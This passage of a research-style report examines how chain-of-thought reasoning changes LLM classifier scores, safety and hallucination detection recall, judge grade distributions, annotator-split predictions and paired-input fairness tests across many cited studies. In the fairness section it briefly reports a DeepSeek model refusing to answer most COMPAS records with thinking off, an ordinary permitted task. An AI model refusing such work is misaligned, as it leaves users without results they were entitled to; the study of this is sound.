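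Written reasoning tends to push scores towards 0 and 1. This can happen even when predictions are spread well across the labels, so it is a different problem from collapse onto one label.

### How a trace pushes the score to an extreme

Take the tweet about the lost bag again. Across all traces, the chance of *sarcastic* was 0.60, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. As the model writes, each sentence changes the odds of the label that will end the text:

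new odds = old odds × (chance of this sentence in traces that end in *sarcastic*) / (chance of it in traces that end in *not sarcastic*)

Suppose the first sentence of a trace notes that nobody enjoys losing a bag, and that such a sentence is four times as common in traces that end in *sarcastic* as in traces that don't. The odds of that label rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. A second sentence of the same strength, on the exaggeration in "best holiday ever", raises the probability to 0.96, and a third raises it to 0.99. If the trace then concludes "So the tweet is sarcastic", the label does little more than repeat that conclusion.

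Sometimes the higher score is justified because the trace brings out something a direct answer missed. But the factor of four measures how well a sentence predicts the label at the end of the trace, not how strongly the tweet supports that label. A trace that begins with a literal reading could cut the odds to a quarter three times and end with a score of 0.02. The average over all traces is still 0.60, but hardly any trace scores near it.

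Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect *implicit answer conditioning*. To test it directly, they had Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, answer open questions about pictures with a reasoning prompt. In the 3,900 cases where the trace mentioned the final answer, they masked every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. They then measured how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 means random order and 1 means perfect order.

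| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions about pictures | Quality of the order |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.498 |
| Reasoning prompt | 0.141 |
| Reasoning prompt, answer masked in the trace | 0.475 |
| Reasoning prompt, as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

The researchers kept the answers fixed, so the masks changed only the scores. Mentions of the answer in the trace therefore account for most of the loss of graded scores. Trace length does not explain the loss, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

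The size of the effect depends on the model. *When Thinking Hurts*, cited earlier for its false-positive rates, also measures how well uncertainty at the answer token separates false "yes" answers from correct ones. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has more uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC was 0.899 for the non-thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.492, about chance, for the thinking version. GLM-4.1V, another thinking model, still reached 0.716. In both thinking models, uncertainty within the reasoning trace separated the answers better than uncertainty at the answer token (0.647 and 0.759), though each figure rests on about 35 false answers. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a confidence score that leaves out the answer tokens for much the same reason.

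### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Raising the threshold lowers a classifier's recall, the share of true cases it finds, and its *false positive rate*, the share of other cases it flags by mistake. A service that screens millions of harmless messages may have to keep the false positive rate at 1% or less, in which case the useful measure is recall at that limit.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this on two tasks in *Reasoning's Razor*. In safety detection, a model judged whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply was unsafe. In hallucination detection, it judged whether an answer contained anything the supplied documents did not support. The main results come from two 8B models fine-tuned for these tasks, a version of Llama-3-8B for safety and Lynx-8B for hallucination. The researchers ran each model with and without written reasoning and used the probability of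 the label token as its score.

With thinking on and the default threshold of 0.5, the models found 76.9% of unsafe texts, with a false positive rate of 15.3%, and 82.9% of hallucinations, with a false positive rate of 17.3%. The table shows the results at higher thresholds.

| Fine-tuned 8B models | Safety, thinking on | Safety, thinking off | Hallucination, thinking on | Hallucination, thinking off |
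|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

Among 10,000 messages of which 100 are unsafe, the thinking classifier at its default setting would find 77 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 1,500 harmless ones. If false alarms were limited to 99, it would find 14 unsafe messages, while the same model without thinking would find 40.

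This loss of recall occurs because reasoning gives some mistakes extreme scores too. If it pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the items in the same order, a threshold of 0.9997 could separate them just as 0.8 did before. But suppose 2% of safe messages score 0.999 after reasoning. A threshold that flags only 1% of safe messages then has to lie above 0.999, and the classifier misses every unsafe message that scores below it. On XSTest, a dataset that tests for excessive caution, the fine-tuned safety model with thinking on found 97.4% of unsafe texts at the default threshold but none at a 1% false-positive rate. With thinking off, it found 78.2% at that same rate.

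To see how errors develop, Chegini and colleagues stopped traces after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers selected these cases for ending in a wrong "unsafe" label, so any average that started lower had to rise. The masking test by Welch and colleagues gives better evidence of the cause.

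Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models without fine-tuning, including QwQ-32B and other models trained to reason. Across both tasks, and including the fine-tuned models, all 19 averages for recall at 1% false positives were higher with thinking off. For safety detection, the gap was 24 points in QwQ-32B but only 2 in Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning (31.8% with thinking off and 29.5% with it on). Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on data that included reasoning traces raised its recall to 40.0% with thinking off and lowered it to 13.8% with thinking on. Much of the gap in this best-known result therefore depends on how the researchers trained the model.

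The gain in accuracy is less general than the paper's title suggests. Thinking raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy by a large amount in hallucination detection. On safety without fine-tuning, it changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +2.5 points in seven of the eight models, while the eighth, a 1B model, gained 11 points.

Some individual datasets show the opposite result. On questions about COVID-19, at a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B had 70.6% recall with thinking on and 26.6% with it off. With thinking on, the false positive rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold did not have to rise far to reach 1%.

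Chegini and colleagues recommend running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores with equal weight. On the COVID-19 questions, this gave 79.2% recall, higher than either score alone. For safety detection with the five ordinary chat models, the average score had about the same recall as the direct score in three models, but was 2 points lower in Llama-3-1B and 3 points lower in Qwen2.5-32B. Adding a direct answer to an existing reasoning run takes few extra tokens.

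They also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall on one set of chat messages from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the direct score generally remained better. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did worse. QwQ-32B's average recall with stated confidence was 10.0% with thinking off and 15.5% with it on, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% using token probabilities and the same prompt. A model that states its confidence uses few distinct numbers, so many items get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

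### Hidden signs of error

Low confidence can also be a sign that an answer may be wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning affects this signal, starting with multiple-choice questions. They measured *entropy*, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when it is spread evenly across the options.

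| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Accuracy | Entropy (paper's scale) | AUROC for spotting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 90.5% | 24.0 | 0.860 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 97.7% | 6.6 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, direct | 67.4% | 67.7 | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasoning | 87.9% | 4.9 | 0.702 |

Reasoning made both models more accurate but made their remaining errors harder to spot. With reasoning, the DeepSeek model was more confident than Llama, even though it was wrong roughly five times as often.

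Some of the fall in AUROC could occur even if no score became less informative. Reasoning probably corrects many of the model's low-confidence mistakes, which are the easiest to detect, so the remaining errors are harder to detect on average. This problem doesn't affect Chegini and colleagues' figures, because the unsafe and safe texts are the same in both conditions.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight ways of detecting false answers to open questions and unfaithful summaries. Reasoning prompts made detection worse in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of method, model, dataset, prompt and way of marking answers, counting small drops as well as large ones. Reasoning can mislead a detector by raising a model's stated certainty in a wrong answer. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer with a stated certainty of 0.2. After a reasoning prompt, it still gave a wrong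 answer but cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose to 1.0. The right film appeared in three of 15 answers sampled for this question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement between samples are more robust than most, although these methods also got worse in half or more of their tests.

### The mean score of a model judge

A model that grades answers from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each grade. Most software keeps only the grade the model writes, which is normally the most probable one. The mean of the distribution contains more information, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that it consistently outperformed the most likely grade. To see why, suppose a judge gives two answers these probabilities:

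| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, direct | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Answer B, direct | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Answer A, after a trace | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Answer B, after a trace | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 |

A and B have the same most likely grade, with or without reasoning. When the judge answers directly, A has the higher mean grade. After a reasoning trace that settles on 4, almost all the probability is on 4, so the mean distinguishes the answers no better than the most likely grade does. If another trace for B happened to settle on 5, B would score a full point higher than A.

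Even so, reasoning can improve a judge's verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that Qwen3 judges are more accurate and less easily biased in thinking mode, averaging 84.45 against 75.57 on a multilingual test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges were less consistent on easy comparisons when prompted not to reason. On hard comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B got worse without reasoning, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

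These results concern the verdicts and grades that the judges wrote out. A reasoning trace can improve the written verdict while making the judge's probabilities over possible answers much less informative. Similarly, in hallucination detection, reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at 1% false positives. Reasoning may therefore be better for picking a winner, but the mean of the score distribution from a direct answer may be better for measuring fine differences in grade.

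### Predicting how people divide

A model can also estimate the split among annotators if the prompt asks for it. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in social media comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared chat models given a direct prompt, the same models given a reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 models trained to reason. They tested each at five sizes from 8B to 671B, with and without worked examples. They obtained the split either by asking for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label or by sampling ten labels, which made 60 setups in total.

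On items where people strongly disagreed, the models trained to reason came closer to the true split than the chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. A reasoning prompt brought the chat models closer in 70% of comparisons. Both figures are for predictions that the models stated as percentages. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and true share of annotators on these items, where 0.20 means 20 percentage points.

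| Gap on divided items, no worked examples | Chat models, direct | Chat models, reasoning prompt | Models trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The models trained to reason did worse than chat models prompted to reason on all five datasets, but better than chat models with a direct prompt on four. With worked examples, they did worse than the directly prompted chat models on four of the five. On a random sample of items, which included many that people agreed on, they had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. The evidence against them therefore comes mostly from items that people disagreed on.

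Every average in the table is worse than a program would get by always answering "50%". Ni and colleagues chose items where the minority label had between a third and a half of the votes, so that program would never be more than 17 points (0.17) off. It would still be useless for finding out which items are divided. Small models trained on thousands of splits in human votes did much better. One of them, ModernBERT, had gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 on every dataset except hate speech, where its gap was 0.25.

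Ni and colleagues suspect that training on maths and code, where each problem has one right answer, teaches a model to look for one right label. They read 40 items on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them alike. V3 considered how people of different backgrounds might react. Forcing the reasoning models to continue thinking rarely helped, so a lack of reasoning was probably not the problem.

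That explanation is plausible but unproven. The 40 items came only from cases where the two models differed, and the models differ in more than their training on maths and code. Four of the five reasoning models were also trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so any tendency in those traces could have carried over to all four.

Reasoning prompts helped the chat models here, which is consistent with the loss of graded scores elsewhere because the tasks differed. In safety detection, the model reasoned toward a label, and the score was taken from the token probability, which is ruined when the model is confident in its last step. Here the model gave the percentage as its answer. It can list reasons why some people would find a comment hateful and others would not, and then write "40%". Confidence in that last step does not harm the written number.

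### Averaging over many traces

Sampling many traces can recover a graded score if the user reports each label's share of the votes instead of only the winner. The user can also average the probability that the model gives a label after each trace. In the tweet example, those probabilities were 0.96, 0.10 or 0.45, depending on the kind of trace. Their average over ten traces has a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the vote share from ten sampled labels. The advantage disappears when every trace ends near 0 or 1, because each probability is then nearly the same as a vote.

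Averaging can't restore a gradation that the traces don't contain. If 97% of traces label a tweet sarcastic but only 60% of people think it is, averaging a thousand traces will give about 0.97. The spread of a model's answers need not match the spread of human opinion.

Ni and colleagues found that stated percentages came closer to the human split than ten sampled labels did in 98% of comparisons on divided items. This comparison may understate how well sampling can work, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly expected a 60–40 split should then give the majority label every time, which would hide the disagreement. Asking each run to answer as one randomly chosen annotator would be a fairer test.

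Welch and colleagues measured how well agreement across ten runs indicated whether Qwen3-VL-8B's answer was right, using the same 0-to-1 scale as in the masking test.

| Quality of the order | Ten runs, direct | Ten runs, reasoning | One direct run, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with pictures (MathVista) | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.432 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.450 |
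| General questions about pictures (OK-VQA) | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.710 |

Reasoning made agreement between runs more informative on three of the four tasks. On pet breeds, the only plain classification task, it made that agreement half as informative, and a single direct run was far more informative than ten reasoned ones. Reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy on that task. When a task gains little from reasoning, a direct score is more informative and takes less compute.

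The rule for combining runs also matters, because a majority vote gives the same label for five votes out of nine as for nine out of nine. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) shows that majority votes and several other common rules give inconsistent results when a judge may declare a tie, and proposes a calibrated rule that uses the full distribution of votes. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the judge so that its distribution of grades matches that of human raters. This addresses cases where all the traces agree but people disagree, which averaging can't do.

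The same limit applies to the judge that grades answers A and B. Averaging the grades from twenty traces would put A ahead again if A's traces ended in 5 more often than B's, but the tie would remain if every trace for both answers ended in 4.

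## Pairs of inputs that should receive the same label

Testing a classifier for unwanted influences does not require human labels. The tester copies an input, changes one detail that should not matter, and checks whether the label changes. For example, if a model predicts that a male credit card holder will miss his next payment, it should predict the same for a woman with an otherwise identical record. The *flip rate* is the share of such pairs whose two inputs get different labels.

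Rerunning a record or trivially rewording it can change the model's label, so a label that flips when the sex is changed does not prove that the model responded to sex. The noise floor is the flip rate from rerunning and rewording alone. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives 80% of records their usual label in 99% of runs, and gives the other 20% their usual label in 70% of runs. Two runs then disagree on 0.8 × 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 10% of records. If changing the sex flipped 11% of labels, that would be hardly any evidence of bias.

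### How often rewording changes the label

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a medical exam with four options per question, to measure the effect of rewording. They left out questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant. In one copy of each description, they swapped all the gendered words. In another, GPT-5.2 reworded a single sentence, changing about as much text as the gender swap did.

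| Answers that changed | Gender swap | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% |

In the 8B model, the gender swap changed about 137 answers and the rewording about 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A reader who saw only the gender swap result might conclude that gender affected one answer in seven. In the 70B model, the gender swap changed slightly more answers than the rewording did (p = 0.04).

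The rewording has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether patients could manage their problem at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

Rerunning the same input usually sets the noise floor too low. In another test, Yang and colleagues edited the gender or style of 100 patient descriptions and put three yes/no questions to two Llama models. The edit changed the answers more than rerunning did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. It also changed them more than rewording did in only two of those 14. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap between 14 and two, and a test with 100 descriptions could miss a small real effect.

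The flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Suppose changing the applicant's sex flips 100 of 1,000 loan decisions, and rewording the input also flips 100. If the man gets the loan in 90 of the flips caused by changing the sex, while the flips caused by rewording have no consistent direction, the model is biased toward men even though the two rates are equal.

Small shifts in probability can also leave the flip rate almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, classify 4,472 people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Turning a man's biography into a woman's cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But the model was usually so certain that gender swaps changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

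### Thinking on and off in the same model

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, used the paired test to compare thinking on and off in three open 32B models: Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They drew 5,000 records from each of three datasets:

- **Adult:** does this person earn more than $50,000 a year?
- **COMPAS:** will this defendant reoffend within two years?
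- **Credit:** will this person default on their next credit card payment?

A fixed template turned each record into a short description. The two versions of an Adult or Credit record differed only in the person's sex and the matching pronouns, and the two versions of a COMPAS record differed only in race (White or non-White). The researchers switched thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block before the answer. With thinking on or off, the models always chose the most probable next token.

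In 41,404 pairs, both versions got a readable yes or no in both settings.

| Number of pairs | Thinking on: same label | Thinking on: different labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off: same label | 37,208 | 3,508 | 40,716 |
| Thinking off: different labels | 620 | 68 | 688 |
| Total | 37,828 | 3,576 | 41,404 |

Thinking removed 620 flips and created 3,508, so the flip rate rose from 1.7% (688 pairs) to 8.6% (3,576 pairs).

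*McNemar's test* checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs that flipped in one setting but not the other, here 620 + 3,508 = 4,128. If thinking had no effect on the flip rate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall in either group. We would then expect about 2,064 created flips, with a standard deviation of √4,128 / 2, or about 32. The actual number, 3,508, is 45 standard deviations higher.

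The pooled figure overstates the certainty because the same records appear once for each model, but the p-value is also 10⁻¹³ or less in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave reasoning prompts to Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have no thinking mode. Across 5,559 pairs, reasoning removed 82 flips and created 614.

Thinking removed 90% of the existing flips and created a flip in only 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed. Created flips still outnumbered removed ones by more than five to one because there were 59 times as many agreeing pairs as flipped pairs, so this ratio is a poor guide to how thinking affects a given pair. Pan and colleagues show that even if thinking changed labels independently within each pair, the larger number of agreeing pairs would lead to more created flips than removed ones.

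A low flip rate can also result from prediction collapse, since a model that always answers "no" never flips. With thinking off, QwQ-32B answered "no" to both versions of 4,981 of the 5,000 COMPAS records. Cohen's kappa can correct for this if it is calculated between the model's labels for the two versions instead of between the model's labels and human labels.

| Calculated from the published counts, thinking off / on | "Yes" labels | Flip rate | Kappa |
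|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Adult | 25% / 28% | 2.1% / 7.9% | 0.94 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B, COMPAS | 35% / 53% | 2.9% / 6.9% | 0.94 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B, Credit | 36% / 34% | 0.5% / 2.1% | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| QwQ-32B, Adult | 15% / 41% | 3.2% / 9.0% | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B, COMPAS | 0.2% / 52% | 0.3% / 7.0% | 0.35 / 0.86 |
| QwQ-32B, Credit | 6% / 42% | 2.5% / 12.0% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, Adult | 25% / 39% | 2.0% / 13.3% | 0.95 / 0.72 |
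| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, COMPAS | 5% / 25% | 0.3% / 12.5% | 0.97 / 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, Credit | 0.4% / 39% | 0.2% / 9.7% | 0.74 / 0.80 |

Turning thinking on raised the flip rate in all nine rows but lowered kappa in only seven. Kappa rose in the other two, where the model had almost never answered "yes" with thinking off. So part of the increase in flips comes from models using both labels more, but in most settings thinking also made the labels less consistent. The DeepSeek result on COMPAS is less certain than the others because the model refused to answer on most records with thinking off, leaving only 1,430 pairs.

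### Flips that cancel out in group averages

Many fairness audits compare groups instead of pairs. For the Adult dataset, the *group disparity* is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model labels as high earners. Thinking raised this disparity in four of the nine settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The largest change was about 3.5 percentage points.

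The group disparity can stay small while the flip rate rises, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. On Adult, thinking created 362 flips in Qwen3-32B. The model labeled only the male version a "high earner" in 186 of them and only the female version in 176. The difference of 10 is 0.2% of the 5,000 pairs. On COMPAS, thinking created almost as many flips in QwQ-32B (351), but the model predicted reoffending for only the non-White version in 269 of them and for only the White version in 82. The group disparity rose from 0.3% to 3.7%.

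Whether label changes that cancel each other out matter depends on the purpose of the audit. A rejected woman who would have been accepted as a man has a complaint, even if a rejected man would have been accepted as a woman. An organisation that checks only its overall acceptance rates would not find either case.

### Where the two versions part

To find out how flips develop, Pan and colleagues divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts. They cut the trace after each part, closed the thinking block and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. They then compared the probability of "yes" between the two versions of the record.

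For created flips, the average gap between the versions grew from 0.02 with thinking off to 0.84 at the end of the trace. The prediction for one version stayed close to its initial value, while the prediction for the other moved towards the opposite label. For removed flips, one version's prediction moved towards the other's, and the gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.02. The researchers also found that the gap grew in created flips when they cut Qwen3-32B's traces into five or twenty parts.

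Part of this pattern follows from the definition of a created flip. If two versions start with the same label and end with different ones, exactly one of them must have changed. The method also shows that the gap grows during the trace and ends close to its maximum. This fits the general tendency of written reasoning to push scores to extremes. Pan and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly makes the model more confident in the direction its reasoning has taken, whether or not that direction is biased.

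### Sex and race, or any change of wording?

Pan and colleagues did not measure how often rewording flips a label, so the rise from 1.7% to 8.6% can't be attributed to sex and race alone. They argue that chance in sampling can't explain the flips, because the models always took the most probable token. That is correct, but sensitivity to wording could still explain them. Changing "he" to "she" can alter one token of the trace, which then affects every token after it. Changing "works" to "is employed" could have the same effect.

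On Adult, the three models together labelled only the man a high earner in 754 created flips and only the woman in 697. That difference could be chance, whereas a stereotype that men earn more should have produced a lopsided split. On COMPAS, QwQ-32B predicted that only the non-White version would reoffend in 269 flips and only the White version in 82. The DeepSeek model's flips split 116 to 63 in the same direction. Both splits are much too uneven to come from instability alone. Qwen3-32B's flips split almost evenly, 174 to 170. Race therefore seems to have influenced two of the models on COMPAS, while many of the other flips may come from a general sensitivity to small edits.

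A direct test would reword each record, changing about as much text as the sex swap does, and then run the reworded version with thinking on and off. If thinking raised the flip rate as much for rewording as for the sex swap, it would have made the labels less stable without making them depend more on sex.

The results also come from models that are fairly small by 2026 standards, with weights compressed to four bits. Each label is based on a single reasoning trace, and a vote over several traces might remove some of the flips.

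Evidence from larger models is limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten moral scenarios, each in three versions that differed in a detail such as nationality, race or occupation. A scenario counted as inconsistent if the model's majority verdict over three runs differed between versions. Madur also tested ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording.

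| Inconsistent out of 10, thinking off / on | Personal details changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Thinking made three models more consistent when personal details changed and none less so, the opposite of the result in the 32B models. However, all of the improvement came from four scenarios, and two additional inconsistencies appeared when only the wording changed. Thinking also differed greatly between models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, while Gemini's "off" setting was its minimum level of thinking. There were too few cases to show that newer models behave differently, but the results are a reason not to assume that the 32B findings apply to them.

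### Stereotype questions

Most research on reasoning and social bias uses stereotype questions instead of paired records. A typical question in BBQ, the most common benchmark, mentions an older and a younger person and asks which is bad with technology. The text contains the answer only in the *unambiguous* version, so the correct choice in the *ambiguous* version is "unknown".

In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (December 2022), Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to ambiguous questions from three stereotype benchmarks. With the phrase added, three GPT-3 models chose "unknown" 8.8 percentage points less often on average. The researchers advised against such prompts for tasks involving inferences about marginalised groups, unless models became better aligned or the prompt included explicit instructions against bias.

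The share of "unknown" answers fell by an average of 11 points in text-davinci-001 and 18 points in text-davinci-002, but rose by 2 points in text-davinci-003, the newest of the three models. With one prompt format, text-davinci-003 improved from 71% to 88% on BBQ. However, its rate of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 78% to 25%.

Two 2025 papers examined the question in models trained to reason. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* compared 8B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models on BBQ and reported that reasoning steps amplified bias. Luo, Maab and colleagues, in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, made a similar comparison and found a similar result on ambiguous questions, where the 32B reasoning model was right 91.7% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 98.7%. The reasoning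 model did better on unambiguous questions, at 95.4% against 89.7%.

Luo and colleagues then switched off thinking in two of the smaller reasoning models. Average accuracy fell by more than 10 points and the bias scores got worse, which suggested that reasoning reduces bias. The comparison between reasoning models and their counterparts had suggested that it increases bias. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models had different training from their counterparts, and a model trained always to reason may work badly when forced to skip that step.

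Biased wording in a reasoning trace is an unreliable sign of a biased answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* and found that the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Reasoning prompts made answers more biased in some of these models and less biased in others.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found a clearer benefit from reasoning in a word-association test. For example, the models paired words about careers or families with men's or women's names. A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means no preference. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, but barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. It did not reduce associations between words with no social meaning, which suggests that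 it allowed some models to detect that a stereotype was involved rather than weakening learned associations in general.

### Why the verdicts differ

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne et al., 2026) measured how often a model chose "unknown" on ambiguous questions about gender, and how much it preferred stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The preference score evidently leaves out the "unknown" answers, because Qwen2.5-32B scored −1 on BBQ while answering "unknown" 99.9% of the time. Multiplying the score by the share of answers other than "unknown" gives the net share of stereotyped answers among all questions.

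| Direct prompt / reasoning prompt | "Unknown" answers | Preference score | Net stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SocioEconomicQA | 95.3% / 92.6% | 0.65 / 0.34 | 3.0% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, StereoSet | 32.2% / 40.4% | 0.15 / 0.20 | 10% / 12% |
| QwQ-32B, SocioEconomicQA | 85.1% / 68.1% | 0.69 / 0.70 | 10% / 22% |

With a reasoning prompt, Qwen2.5-7B chose "unknown" less often but had a weaker preference for stereotypes when it chose a person. Llama-3-8B chose "unknown" more often but had a stronger preference for stereotypes when it chose a person. QwQ-32B's preference hardly changed, but its net share of stereotyped answers doubled because it chose a person more often. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, a study could call the effect of reasoning good or bad depending on whether it reported only the rate of "unknown" answers or only the preference for stereotypes. For QwQ-32B,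 a study that reported only the preference would miss the increase in stereotyped answers.

Each common measure also has a trivial way to get a perfect score:

| Measure | A useless classifier that scores perfectly |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Always gives the same label |
| Group disparity | Gives each group "yes" at random, equally often |
| Share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions | Always answers "unknown" |
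| Preference for stereotyped answers | Picks one of the two people at random |

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain reasoning prompt with one that also told the model to rely only on the text and watch for bias. The second prompt cut Qwen3-14B's error rate on ambiguous questions from 1.3% to 0.2%, but raised it on unambiguous questions from 11% to 29%, mostly because the model answered "unknown" when the text contained the answer.

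## Distracting details, order of options and form of the prompt

Like sex and race, irrelevant facts in the input, the order of the options and the form of the prompt should not affect the label if the judgement required is the same. Written reasoning might make a model less sensitive to such changes, because the model can pick out the relevant facts before it answers, but each extra sentence could also introduce an irrelevant fact.

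### Distracting content

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked nine reasoning models to predict students' grades, from 0 to 10, using 500 descriptions based on a public dataset about how the students lived. Each description gave the student's hours of study along with details such as sleep and stress. Study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the grade, while several of the other details had little or none. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning by turning thinking off or asking for increasingly large token budgets. They ran OpenAI's models, which always think, at low, medium and high effort instead.

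Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time, which is a sensible prior. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions correlated less with study time and more with sleep and stress, and its errors grew.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini clearly got worse in this way, and DeepSeek-R1 got somewhat worse. Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four models showed no clear trend. When the researchers let the models determine their own trace length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse with longer traces.

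Worked examples largely removed the problem. With eight or sixteen other students and their grades in the prompt, every model made smaller errors, and in eight of the nine models the typical error no longer changed by more than 0.05 grade points as reasoning grew longer. In the traces, models searched the examples for the most similar students. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicated that sleep barely mattered in this dataset, and many people would have expected it to matter. The models therefore failed partly because they lacked information that the labelled examples supplied.

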